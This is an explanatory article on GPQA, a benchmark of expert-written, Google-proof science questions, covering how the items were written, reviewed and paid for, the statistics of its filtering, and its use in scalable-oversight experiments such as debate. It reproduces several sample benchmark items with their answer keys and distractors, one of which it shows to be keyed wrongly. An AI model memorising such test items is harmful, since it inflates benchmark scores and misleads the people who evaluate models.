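# Google-proof science questions written by experts: how they are made, checked and outgrown by AI models

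## What a Google-proof question is and why researchers wanted them

A Google-proof question is one that skilled people from outside its field usually get wrong, even with plenty of time and free use of the web. Specialists write such questions, mostly about the natural sciences, to test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The best-known collection is GPQA, the "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark", which covers biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein, Samuel Bowman and six co-authors released it in November 2023. They wanted to study how people could supervise an AI whose answers they can't check themselves, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have also quoted GPQA scores when launching products.

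A benchmark is a set of tasks used to score AI systems by how many they get right. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Rein described how scores on a benchmark usually change over time. Models do badly at first, developers improve them, and eventually scores reach 100%, or as close to it as errors in the benchmark allow. Researchers call this last stage saturation.

GPQA's questions are multiple choice, with four options each. The answer key lists one option as correct, and the other three are distractors, wrong answers meant to look plausible. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%, called the chance level, so the scale effectively starts there rather than at zero.

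A person who knows the answers to a share *k* of four-option questions and guesses blindly at the rest has an expected accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Non-experts with web access scored 34% on GPQA, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026). By this formula, they knew the answers to only 12% of the questions. That figure is crude, because real people rule out an option or two before they guess, but a score of 34% clearly reflects much less knowledge than it appears to.

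### Why the older exam questions wore out

Before GPQA, the usual test of a model's knowledge was MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in September 2020. It has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to international law. Most models then scored near chance, and the best, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would score about 89.8%.

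By mid-2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model all scored around 88% on MMLU. The test was no use for ranking them, and it left little room for better models to score higher. Reviewers who checked 5,700 of the questions by hand estimated that 6.5% of MMLU contained an error. In the virology section, they found errors in 57% of the questions.

MMLU had another weakness, separate from its high scores. People without expertise could answer some of its questions with a search engine. In one medical question, a surgeon operating on a man with thyroid cancer ties off several blood vessels in his neck, and afterwards his calcium and parathyroid hormone are both low. The test-taker has to choose which vessel the surgeon damaged, and the options are branches of three arteries and a tributary of a vein. Someone who has never studied anatomy can look up each step. Low calcium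 with low parathyroid hormone points to the parathyroid glands, the glands get their blood mainly from the inferior thyroid artery, and that artery is a branch of the thyrocervical trunk, which is one of the options.

A model trained on a large part of the web could answer the same question by working through the anatomy or by reproducing a passage that links this operation to this artery, and it would earn the same mark either way. A correct answer to a question that can be looked up is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

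GPQA dealt with this by giving each question to capable non-experts with unrestricted web access and recording how they did. A chemistry question that a physicist can answer with a browser and half an hour can be solved by finding the right page. If most such people fail, the question takes more than ordinary searching, and anyone who gets it right has something they lacked.

GPQA comes in three nested versions. The extended set contains every question collected, before any filtering. The main set has 448 questions. The Diamond set has the 198 questions that passed the strictest check against experts' answers, and most people now use it to evaluate models. Each Diamond question counts for about half a percentage point of the score, and random guessing would get roughly 50 of them right.

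### Supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor

People train and check language models largely by judging the quality of what the models produce. This gets harder as models take on work that needs expertise their supervisors don't have, and researchers call the search for methods that keep working scalable oversight. In a May 2026 interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which The Transcript Desk edited as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein called this problem "a major motivation for GPQA". In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk from the month after GPQA's release, Bowman (2023) described the goal in stronger terms, as a method for getting models to reliably answer "factual questions that no human could otherwise answer".

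This is hard to study by experiment because if no human can answer a question, no human can score the experiment. Researchers can get around that problem by using questions that some people can answer and having other people supervise the model. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021 and called it "sandwiching", and Bowman and colleagues used it in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022). The researchers pick a task on which a model does better than a typical person but worse than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. The researchers keep the experts' answers hidden until the end, then use them to check whether the non-experts trusted the model only when it was right.

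So the questions need an answer that somebody has established, and the supervisor must be unable to find it. The second condition is easy to underrate. In the 2022 experiments, people who talked with a model did better on MMLU questions than either the people or the model alone, which seemed encouraging for oversight. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias*, they found that participants who continued the conversation past one turn were less likely to be right. Some of the gains may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise accepting the model's answer. A team can outperform both its members this way without ever catching the model in a mistake.

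Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment with questions chosen to be too hard for the participants. They recruited 192 people and gave them two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants scored 55% on their own, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while the model scored 75%. After talking with the model they reached 69%, or 73% if they had first read arguments for both answers, so they no longer outperformed it. In a second study, participants checked a model's answers by researching online and became more confident in those answers, including the wrong ones. This is a good reason to test non-experts with web access rather than assume that searching will correct their mistakes.

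Researchers have also tried other ways to ensure that supervisors know less than the models they judge. Rein's *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* (2024) describes a project in which non-programmers judged answers to programming questions while models argued for one answer or the other. The team dropped it, mainly because the models would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions. Other experimenters have hidden a reference text from the judge and shown it to the models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that this barrier is artificial, because a judge who hasn't seen a document is in a different position from one who couldn't follow it. Google-proof questions avoid this objection because the gap in knowledge is real.

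Jiang and colleagues used GPQA in this way in July 2026. They gave questions from GPQA and two newer collections, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, to two pairs of capable models: GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. They kept only the 620 cases, 227 of them from GPQA, in which the two models in a pair disagreed and one was right. A much weaker model, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B, served as the judge and chose an answer after reading what the stronger models, the consultants, had written.

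In a debate, each consultant had to defend its original answer for five turns, whatever the other argued. In disagreement resolution, the procedure Jiang and colleagues proposed, the consultants worked together. At each turn, a consultant read the other's argument, identified the crux (the premise or step behind their disagreement), revised its confidence, and either kept its answer or switched to the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed, or after five turns. For comparison, the judges also answered questions after reading arguments from two consultants who never interacted, and answered questions with no help.

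| What the judge had to go on | Accuracy, all three sets | Accuracy, GPQA cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the question | 19.6% | 24.1% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% | 56.3% |
| A debate | 49.2% | 57.5% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% | 71.2% |
| No judge: the stronger consultant's own answer | 64.6% | 62.9% |

The GPQA column averages the four combinations of consultant pair and judge. Without help, the judges scored at chance level on those cases. An oversight experiment needs this, because any gain must then have come from the consultants. One of the two answers offered was always right, so guessing would have scored 50%, and debate did no better than that across the three sets. Disagreement resolution did considerably better, and on GPQA it even beat the stronger consultant.

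It is less clear how much oversight the judge provided. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the two consultants agreed on the right answer. Such a judge would not protect against consultants that agreed on a false answer, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honest. The benefit also depended on a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as consultants, the weakest judges scored about six points higher than with debate, while stronger judges scored about three points lower.

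None of the judges were people, either. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) had human judges read debates about little-known developments in science and technology, using its own questions instead of GPQA's. Reading a debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%. We therefore shouldn't assume that debate's poor results on GPQA apply to human supervisors. The model judges also knew most of the answers before the debate began, which Google-proof questions are supposed to prevent.

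GPQA was most useful for oversight research when it was new. GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond set, a little above the non-experts and well below the experts, as sandwiching requires. By September 2025, when Rein recorded the AXRP interview, he considered the set mostly saturated or close to it. Non-experts can still supervise, but a model that is nearly always right makes very few errors for them to catch. Researchers can get more use out of the set by keeping only the questions on which two models disagree, as Jiang and colleagues did.

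### Three kinds of difficulty

GPQA questions are hard, but "hard" can mean at least three things. An outsider may be unable to find the answer by searching, experts in the field may struggle with the question, or the answer may take many steps of reasoning to reach. A question can be hard in any of these ways without the others, though people often treat them as one property.

A question can be easy for an expert and still be hard to answer by searching. The reason a routine purification has gone wrong, for example, may take one step to explain and be obvious to anyone who works in a chemistry laboratory, but an outsider could search all afternoon without knowing which words to type. By contrast, hardly any physicist could recall the half-life of an obscure isotope to four digits, but it is listed in a public database.

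Some puzzles take many steps but no expertise, such as a set that Zollicoffer and colleagues used alongside GPQA Diamond. Several people each hold an object, they swap objects in pairs a number of times, and the solver must work out who ends up with what. Losing track of a single swap leads to a wrong answer. But these puzzles aren't Google-proof, because a patient person with no special knowledge will solve them without searching the web.

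Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, put a similar point to Rein. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes most people a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for people who know how. The equation still seems harder because people have to learn calculus first. Rein agreed that this difference matters. His later work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, deliberately tries to set expertise aside by ranking tasks by how long they take people who already have the relevant background. Rein thinks this comes closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires.

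GPQA directly tested whether its questions resist searching, by letting non-experts search. But a page that is useless to a non-expert may still be good training material for a model. A non-expert's failed search therefore doesn't rule out "approximate retrieval", a worry that the host, Tim Scarfe, raised in the interview that The Transcript Desk edited. In approximate retrieval, a model pieces an answer together from similar examples it has seen, without being able to work it out.

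How hard the questions are for experts is less clear. Specialists agreed with the answer key only 65% of the time across all the questions collected, partly because some questions were faulty. But the Diamond set favours questions that experts got right. Zollicoffer and colleagues call it the hardest subset, which is fair if they mean hard for outsiders.

People disagree most about how many steps of reasoning the questions take. From the New World's *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark*, a short polemic, complains that companies present GPQA as a test of reasoning when its whole design rests on generalists failing, and concludes that it tests only very specific expertise. That conclusion goes too far. The failure of generalists shows that a question needs specialist knowledge, but not that the knowledge is enough to answer it. Someone who has taken calculus still has to work through a differential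 equation to solve it. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead describe the Diamond questions as demanding deep, multi-step reasoning. That may well be true of many of them, but the validators' scores can't establish it, because they record who got a question right and not how many steps it took.

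## How the questions are written, reviewed and paid for

Six specialists worked on each GPQA question. One wrote it, two others from the same field answered it, and three from other fields tried to answer it using the web. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, explained in its podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the specialists tested one another's questions. A chemist could write chemistry questions, check a colleague's chemistry questions, and try to answer physics questions as a non-expert.

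### From draft to final check

The writer first wrote a question, four options, and an explanation of why one of them was right. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a results page from a company that tests language models, reproduces five worked examples from a prompt that GPQA's creators published. One is about a three-dimensional harmonic oscillator, which is a particle pulled towards a central point by a spring-like force. In quantum mechanics, this system can have only certain energies, and several states can share the same energy. The solver has to find the energy of the third excited state, which is the third level above the lowest, and the number of independent states that have it.

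The particle can gain energy in each of three directions, in steps of ħω, where ω is the oscillator's angular frequency and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If it has gained *n* steps in total, its energy is (*n* + 3/2)ħω. The lowest level has *n* = 0, so the third excited state has *n* = 3 and an energy of (9/2)ħω. The number of states is the number of ways to divide three steps among three directions. All three steps can go in one direction (3 ways), two can go in one direction and one in another (6 ways), or each direction can get one (1 way). That makes 10 states, which matches the general formula, (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2.

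| Option | Energy | States | Slip that leads there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11π²ħ²/(2*mr*²) | 3 | Solving for a particle in a box |
| B | (9/2)ħω | 10 | None, this is the correct answer |
| C | 11π²ħ²/(2*mr*²) | 10 | Taking the energy from the box but the count from the oscillator |
| D | (9/2)ħω | 3 | Taking the count from the box, or counting only the states with all three steps in one direction |

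The wrong values come from another standard exercise, in which a particle moves freely inside a cube and can't leave it. Its energies depend on the sum of the squares of three whole numbers, each at least 1. The smallest possible sums are 3, 6, 9 and 11, so the third excited state has a sum of 11. Three states share that sum, because the numbers are 3, 1 and 1, and the 3 can go in any of three places. Option A would therefore be correct for the cube, except that it has *r*, the particle's distance from the centre, where the cube's width should be.

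That substitution makes the question easier than it looks. The particle's distance from the centre varies, so a fixed energy level can't depend on it. A careful solver can therefore reject A and C without solving the problem, and then has an even chance of guessing right. Option C is also weak because few people would confuse the two problems when finding the energy but still get the count right. It seems to be there mainly to complete the pattern of two energies and two counts.

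The first expert validator answered the draft question, compared their answer with the writer's, and commented. This step was meant to catch wrong answer keys, missing information and wording that allowed two defensible answers. For example, if the writer had asked for the third *level*, a physicist might have counted the lowest level as the first and arrived at (7/2)ħω and 6 states. The expert could use the writer's explanation to tell whether a disagreement came from their own mistake or from a flaw in the question.

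The writer then revised the question once, and a second expert answered the new version to test the revised wording and give a second opinion on the answer. Finally, three non-experts with unrestricted web access tried the question, to catch any that an outsider could look up or answer by eliminating options. The validators' answers determined which of GPQA's three sets the question qualified for.

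Writers did not revise their questions again after the second expert's check, so any fault found then stayed in. Rein described a physics question on quantum computing where the first expert admitted to a careless mistake, accepted the writer's answer and liked the question. The second expert pointed out that it applied a technical term to the wrong kind of object, but the writer had already made the only revision. *FrontierScience* (2026), which introduced a later set of science problems, describes a stricter rule under which the organisers discarded any question that the writer and reviewer did not agree on.

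### Making a question hard to look up

One way to make a question hard to answer by searching is to require several facts that don't appear together on any page. Another of the published examples lists four proteins that work in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, and the solver has to pick the one whose mutations a father is least likely to pass on. Children get their mitochondria almost entirely from their mother, but mitochondria carry only a few genes. Most of the proteins they use come from genes in the cell's nucleus, which both parents pass on, so the solver has to find out where each of the four genes is. Only the gene for NADH dehydrogenase 2 is in the mitochondria.

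One of the wrong options is also a good trap because its gene is on the X chromosome, which a father never passes to his sons. Someone who looks that up might choose it, forgetting that he does pass the chromosome to his daughters. Still, the question is probably not very hard to answer by searching. An outsider who knows that the genes' locations matter can answer it by combining the results of four quick searches.

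A writer can also invent a specific case, so that no page contains the answer and the solver has to work it out. In one of the chemistry examples, someone dissolves 0.056 grams of iron in 10 millilitres of hydrobromic acid and then gradually adds potassium permanganate solution. The permanganate reacts first with the iron and then with the bromide from the acid. The solver has to find the equivalence points, which are the volumes of solution added when the iron and then the bromide are used up.

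The answer key puts the two points at 25 and 35 millilitres, but the quantities in the question give 10 and 20. There is one millimole of iron, and each unit of permanganate reacts with five units of iron, so the iron uses up 0.2 millimoles of permanganate. At the stated concentration of 0.02 moles per litre, that is 10 millilitres. The bromide uses up another 10. No option has those values, though a chemist might still choose the keyed answer because it is the only one with two points 10 millilitres apart. With an invented case, the writer can't check the answer against a published source either, so an arithmetic mistake can survive unless a reviewer redoes the calculation.

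Inventing a case also hinders people more than it hinders current AI models. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes results for 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. An AI agent that could search the literature and run calculations answered 98% correctly.

Some knowledge is hard to find because people say it more often than they write it down. In another example, a chemist leaving the laboratory complains that their compounds are "on top of each other", and the solver has to say what this means. The chemist is talking about chromatography, which separates the substances in a mixture by how far they travel through a material. These compounds travelled about the same distance because they have similar polarity, roughly how unevenly electric charge is spread across a molecule. Searching for the phrase gives an outsider little help. The wrong options include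 the literal reading, that the molecules are sticking to each other.

Good distractors make all of these methods work better. A non-expert with a browser usually finds something relevant, such as a formula or half of the explanation, and that may be enough to eliminate absurd options. But if the wrong options match the results of common mistakes, the searcher can misapply the formula, see the result among the options and feel sure of it. Education researchers use the same principle. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which introduced a dataset of students' answers, describes effective distractors as "wrong for a reason". Its example is the sum of 1/2 and 1/3, where 2/5 is a good distractor because many students add the numerators and the denominators separately, while 1/5 is weaker because it doesn't correspond to any obvious mistake.

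The genetics example in GPQA's prompt has especially good distractors. One person in 400 has a cancer that develops only in people with two copies of a certain gene variant, and the solver has to find the share of people who carry one copy and stay healthy. Under the usual assumptions, the share with two copies is the square of the variant's frequency, so the frequency is 1/20, or 20/400, and the other version of the gene has a frequency of 19/20. The product of the two frequencies is 19/400. The solver then doubles it, because the variant can come from either parent, to get the answer, 38/400. The three distractors are 1/400, 20/400 and 19/400. Each comes up on the way to the right answer, so a solver who stops too early can find a matching option.

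However, any introductory genetics text explains this calculation, so an outsider who finds one and follows every step will get the answer. Plausible distractors can mislead someone who half understands a method, but they don't make the method harder to find, so GPQA needed the non-expert test as well as skilled writers.

### Paying people to try

The non-expert test works only if the non-experts really try to answer. If they earn the same fee for any answer, they do best by guessing and moving on, and the data don't show whether a wrong answer was a guess or a real attempt. GPQA therefore offered them large bonuses for correct answers. They spent more than 35 minutes on each question on average, which Rein attributed to the bonuses and their own interest.

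Writers need a more complicated incentive, with a bonus that depends on both experts agreeing with their answers and non-experts failing. If only non-expert failure counted, the easiest way to earn the bonus would be to write vague questions or questions with the wrong answer marked as correct. Rewarding only expert agreement would encourage easy questions.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), an earlier New York University paper that Bowman co-authored, describes such a scheme in detail. The researchers collected four-option questions about stories and articles of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. They paid writers $12.50 for ten questions, plus $1.20 for each question that met three conditions: most readers with unlimited time chose the writer's answer, most said the question was answerable and unambiguous, and most readers in a hurry got it wrong. The hurried readers could see the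 text for only 40 seconds, long enough to skim it or search for a keyword. They served much the same purpose as GPQA's non-experts, since a question they could answer didn't require the understanding the researchers wanted to test.

Writers earned the bonus on an average of 4.2 of every ten questions, which raised their pay to $17.54. Between rounds they got feedback, including which wrong option readers had found most tempting, to help them write better distractors. Pang and colleagues dropped two writers whose questions met the conditions too rarely.

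Validators with unlimited time earned a 50-cent bonus for each question on which they agreed with the majority about both the answer and whether the question was clear. The bonus encouraged careful reading, but it could also discourage complaints. Most questions were clear, so a validator with doubts about one usually had a better chance of being paid by not mentioning them.

The hurried readers earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Their accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. How hard a question is to answer by searching therefore depends partly on who is searching. A physicist might fail an organic chemistry question if it is their first, but answer it correctly after practicing on fifty others.

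### What each question cost

GPQA cost about $120,000 to produce, not counting Rein's salary, and the specialists earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein gave a rough breakdown of the time spent on each question. The costs below come from multiplying his figures by $100 an hour.

| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 30 minutes | $50 |
| Two expert checks | 2 × 15 minutes | $50 |
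| Three non-expert attempts | 3 × 20 minutes | $100 |
| Total | 2 hours | $200 |

A budget of $120,000 would pay for about 600 questions at about $200 each. Only 198 reached the Diamond set, so the whole budget comes to about $600 per Diamond question. On these figures, filtering roughly triples the price of a question, and testing a question on non-experts costs twice as much as writing it.

The breakdown is approximate. It allows 20 minutes for each non-expert attempt, but the attempts took more than 35 minutes on average. At $100 an hour, that extra time would raise the cost to at least $275 per question. Yet even if the $120,000 covered only the main set's 448 questions, that would be about $268 each. Either the other steps took less time than Rein's round figures suggest, or the non-experts weren't paid in full for the extra time they chose to spend.

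Checking also took up most of the budget for QuALITY, whose questions cost $9.10 each, including the cost of discarded questions. Writing made up about a quarter of the cost, as in Rein's breakdown. GPQA's questions cost more than twenty times as much because they took longer to write and check, and science specialists charge more. QuALITY's writers earned about $21 an hour and took around five minutes per question.

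These costs help explain why GPQA's writers revised their questions only once. A second revision would have needed a third expert check to test the final wording. At 15 minutes each, those checks would have added about $25 per question, or $15,000 for 600 questions, plus pay for the writers' extra work. Nobody knew in 2023 that the set would become so widely used, which makes the expense seem affordable in hindsight. With a fixed budget, more checking also means fewer questions. Rein estimated that if experts spent much more time on each question, the total cost could reach the high hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

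Some newer benchmarks already cost millions of dollars to build, according to the host of Epoch AI's podcast, who asked whether this could continue when models master them within a year or two. Burnham thought GPQA had been worth the money because it came out before today's reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and it still took about two years to saturate. Burnham also suggested judging benchmark budgets as a share of AI companies' revenue, and by that measure even a few million dollars is very little.

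Organisers can't recruit the right people with money alone. QuALITY hired 22 writers from 169 applicants on a freelancing site, but expertise in a narrow area of physics or chemistry is much rarer. Rein found that the people with the most expertise usually have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. At these rates, a professor would earn about $50 per question, so organisers have to rely on specialists who want to contribute to AI evaluation for its own sake.

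Finding validators can be even harder than finding writers, because a validator has to answer questions on whatever topic the writer chose. Two experts in the same subfield may know different things, so a question about an obscure reaction needs a validator who also knows that reaction.

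## How expert and non-expert answers validate a question

Two experts and three non-experts answered each GPQA question. If the experts chose the option in the answer key, that was evidence that the question had one objective answer, while failure by the non-experts was evidence that searching wasn't enough to answer it.

A question has to be tested on both experts and non-experts. If the wrong answer is marked as correct, the question looks Google-proof because nothing that non-experts find online supports that answer. Experts will agree on the answer to any standard textbook exercise, including one that an outsider could look up, so their agreement doesn't show that a question is Google-proof.

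Both tests record which option people chose, but not why. One expert who checked the quantum computing question with the misapplied term commented that a solver could find the answer by eliminating options that failed two mathematical conditions. An expert's agreement shows that they can tell which option the writer had in mind. Usually they choose it because it is right, but they may also choose it for a mistaken reason or because the other three are worse. Similarly, a non-expert may fail because they searched for the wrong terms, gave up early, or misread the right page.

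### What the 65%, 74% and 34% figures describe

Experts chose the keyed answer 65% of the time. This figure covers the extended set, before any filtering. In the other 35% of cases, either the question or the expert was at fault. GPQA's creators read all the experts' comments to find out which, and in a quarter of the disagreements the expert had admitted to a mistake or described making one. Counting those cases as agreement gives an adjusted figure:

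65% + (0.25 × 35%) ≈ 74%

Rein treated 74% as an estimate of the share of questions with a single objective answer, and so as a rough accuracy ceiling for the extended set. By that estimate, up to 26% of the questions were faulty. The true share of faulty questions could be lower, because some experts surely made mistakes they didn't notice or mention. It could also be higher, because an expert who guesses on a faulty question will match the answer key about one time in four.

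The raw 65% is weak evidence of how many questions were faulty. Let *s* be the share of questions that are sound and *a* be the experts' accuracy on those. If experts match a faulty key a quarter of the time, their overall rate of agreement is *sa* + (1 − *s*)/4. This equals 65% if no questions are faulty and experts are right 65% of the time, if 20% are faulty and experts get 75% of the sound ones right, or if about 47% are faulty and experts never make mistakes. In their comments, experts admitted to mistakes in about 9% of all their answers, which rules out the last possibility but still leaves a wide range for the share of faulty questions.

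Zollicoffer and colleagues instead describe the 74% as the experts' accuracy after excluding questions the experts had identified as flawed. The adjustment would then correct for bad questions rather than the experts' own mistakes. Rein's account is more convincing because he led the project and his numbers reproduce the 74%. Discarding questions would raise accuracy from 65% to 74% only if about one in eight were dropped.

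Non-experts scored 34% and experts scored 65%. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute both scores to the 448 questions of the main set, but Rein's 65% covers the extended set, so the 34% most likely does too. Correcting for guessing lowers the non-experts' score to 12% and the experts' to 53%, so the gap in knowledge is wider than the gap in raw scores.

The 65% is also the combined score of specialists who each answered only questions from their own field. If biology, physics and chemistry each made up a third of the set, one expert taking the whole test would get about 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two, or about 44% overall.

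### The rules for the Diamond set

A question qualified for the Diamond set if it met two conditions:

1. Both experts chose the keyed answer, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
2. At most one of the three non-experts chose the keyed answer.

Sources agree on the second condition. Vals AI describes it as at most one of three non-experts answering correctly, while Zollicoffer and colleagues require a majority to answer incorrectly. With three non-experts, the two are equivalent.

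Papers differ more on the first condition. Zollicoffer and colleagues require both experts to be right, and so does *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), a statistical search for errors in several benchmarks. The exception for a demonstrable mistake comes from Rein. It makes sense because an expert can drop a minus sign on a sound question, but somebody has to judge whether the mistake was clear. The first expert also commented after comparing answers with the writer, and a confident explanation can wrongly persuade people that they made a mistake.

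These rules help to catch a common error. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a page from a company that tests AI models, applies the 65% expert and 34% non-expert accuracy figures to the 198 Diamond questions. The non-expert figure can't be right. If at most one in three non-experts answered each question correctly, their accuracy on the whole set can't exceed 33.3%. The expert figure is possible, but only if 70% of the Diamond questions qualified through the exception.

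### What the filter lets through

A simple probability model shows how much three non-experts can reveal about a question. It assumes that they work independently and that each has the same chance *p* of answering correctly. The question passes if all three fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)³, or if exactly one succeeds, which has probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Its chance of passing is the sum of the two.

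| Each non-expert's chance of answering correctly | Question's chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 25% (blind guessing) | 84% |
| 34% (GPQA's average) | 73% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 28% |
| 80% | 10% |

If non-experts had the average 34% chance of answering each question correctly, the filter would reject 27% of the questions just because two or three people got lucky. A question that 80% of non-experts can answer would pass one time in ten. Three people's results are therefore fairly weak evidence about any single question.

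The filter works better on a whole set of questions than on a single one. Suppose non-experts have an 80% chance of answering correctly on an easy tenth of the questions and a 29% chance on the rest, which keeps the average at 34%. About 10% of the easy questions pass the filter, compared with 80% of the others, so the share of easy questions falls from one in ten to about one in seventy.

Real non-experts aren't fully independent, because they use the same search engines and see the same pages. They may all find the same worked solution or choose the same distractor. In the extreme case, all three always succeed or fail together, so the second and third attempts add no information. A question that each non-expert has an 80% chance of answering correctly then passes 20% of the time instead of 10%.

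The same approach works for the experts. Suppose 20% of the questions are faulty, and experts match a faulty key one time in four but answer sound questions correctly 80% of the time. As shares of all the questions, those on which both experts match the key are:

- Sound questions: 0.8 × 0.8² = 51.2%
- Faulty questions: 0.2 × 0.25² = 1.25%

Faulty questions therefore make up 1.25/(51.2 + 1.25), or about 2%, of those that pass. In a set of 198, that would be about five questions.

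Requiring both experts to match the answer key also rejects 36% of the sound questions. If only one had to match, 96% of the sound questions would pass, but about 10% of the questions that passed would be faulty.

The 2% figure depends heavily on the assumption that experts match a faulty key only by luck. If the writer's error is a common misconception, the experts may share it. If they match faulty keys half the time, about 9% of the questions that pass are faulty. The exception for demonstrable mistakes could also let more faulty questions through. If only one expert matches the key and the other concedes a mistake in a quarter of such cases, whether or not the question is sound, the faulty share rises from 2% to about 5%. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since an expert who was right should find it harder to point to a mistake.

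Non-experts don't help remove faulty questions. If they match an incorrect answer key only by chance, the question passes their test 84% of the time, more often than a typical sound question does.

A later review of the Diamond set found a share of doubtful questions close to the model's estimate. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) hired 20 new experts, 17 with PhDs in a relevant field, and marked 7 of the 198 questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the new experts disagreed with the writers. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's own validators had already doubted the answer. However, the new experts reviewed worked solutions that led to the keyed answer, so they may have missed faults they would have noticed by solving the questions themselves.

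With only two experts, it is also hard to tell a faulty question from a difficult one. In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), eight chemists answered 600 four-option questions about why a chemical effect occurs. They answered each question before seeing the text of the research paper behind it. At least five of the eight chose the answer marked correct on 94% of the questions.

A panel of that size can still approve a sound question when a few experts answer it wrong. If experts answer sound questions correctly 80% of the time, as in the model above, two experts will both match the answer key on only 64% of them, but at least five out of eight will match it on about 94%. Requiring two out of two experts to match the key therefore rejects many sound questions, and doesn't show which of the rejected questions are flawed.

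### Why the validators' scores are not a fair baseline

A human baseline for the Diamond set would show how well people do on the questions that models answer. The validators have already answered every question, but selection bias makes their scores a misleading baseline, because their answers also determined which questions got into the set.

If non-experts had a 34% chance of answering each question in the extended set correctly, 39% of the questions that passed the filter would have no correct answers from the three non-experts, and 61% would have one. The non-experts' recorded accuracy on these questions would therefore be only 20%, which is worse than blind guessing. Yet the questions would be no harder than the ones the filter rejected, and three new non-experts would average 34% on them.

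The bias goes the other way for experts. If a question passes only when both validators match the key, their recorded accuracy on the passing questions is 100%. If 20% of the original questions are faulty and experts answer 80% of the sound ones correctly, new experts would score only about 79% on the questions that passed.

Using the validators' scores on questions their own answers helped select would make experts look better than they are and non-experts look worse. Filtering also selects some questions that really are easier for experts and harder for non-experts, because questions differ in difficulty. To separate that effect from luck, researchers have to test people who had no part in choosing the questions.

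### OpenAI's test of PhD holders

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the reasoning model o1, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs for such a test, using Diamond questions, and that o1 outscored them. The experts scored about 70%. This test is almost certainly the source of the 70% expert baseline in OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), although that baseline appears beside GPT-4's score from November 2023, when GPQA was released, ten months before the test.

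| Score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's expert validators | Extended set |
| 74% | The same experts, counting admitted mistakes as agreement | Extended set |
| 34% | GPQA's non-expert validators, with web access | Most likely the extended set |
| About 70% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond set |

The 70% scored by OpenAI's experts is a much better baseline for the Diamond set than the validators' scores, because OpenAI's experts didn't help to choose the questions. But it is surprisingly low, only about five points above what GPQA's experts scored on the unfiltered questions, even though the Diamond set leaves out most of the questions that experts disagreed about. OpenAI's experts may have had less time, weaker incentives or a poorer match between their specialties and the questions.

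Faulty questions can explain only a small part of the 30 points that OpenAI's experts lost. Even if all seven questions that Recchia and colleagues marked as unreliable were faulty, and the experts missed every one, that would account for only 3.5 points. Most of the remaining loss must come from the experts' own mistakes. A model can therefore score well above the experts by answering valid science questions correctly.

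OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of experts, how many questions each answered, whether they stayed within their own fields, how long they had, or whether they could search the web. Without these details, even the statistical uncertainty of their score is unclear. If the experts gave one answer to each of the 198 questions, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. With 50 answers, it would be about 13 points. o1 scored 77%, so its lead over the experts could be real or mostly noise.

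OpenAI published o1's results by subject, which ranged from 65% in chemistry to 93% in physics, but there was no matching breakdown for the experts. A chemist might therefore have beaten o1 at chemistry even though the experts as a group scored lower. OpenAI wrote that the result didn't mean o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

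### Whether the human scores are too low

If people do badly because of how researchers tested them, models look better by comparison, and the questions look more Google-proof than they are. Many benchmarks may have this problem. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that found small samples, participants chosen for convenience, different questions for people and models, and no estimates of uncertainty.

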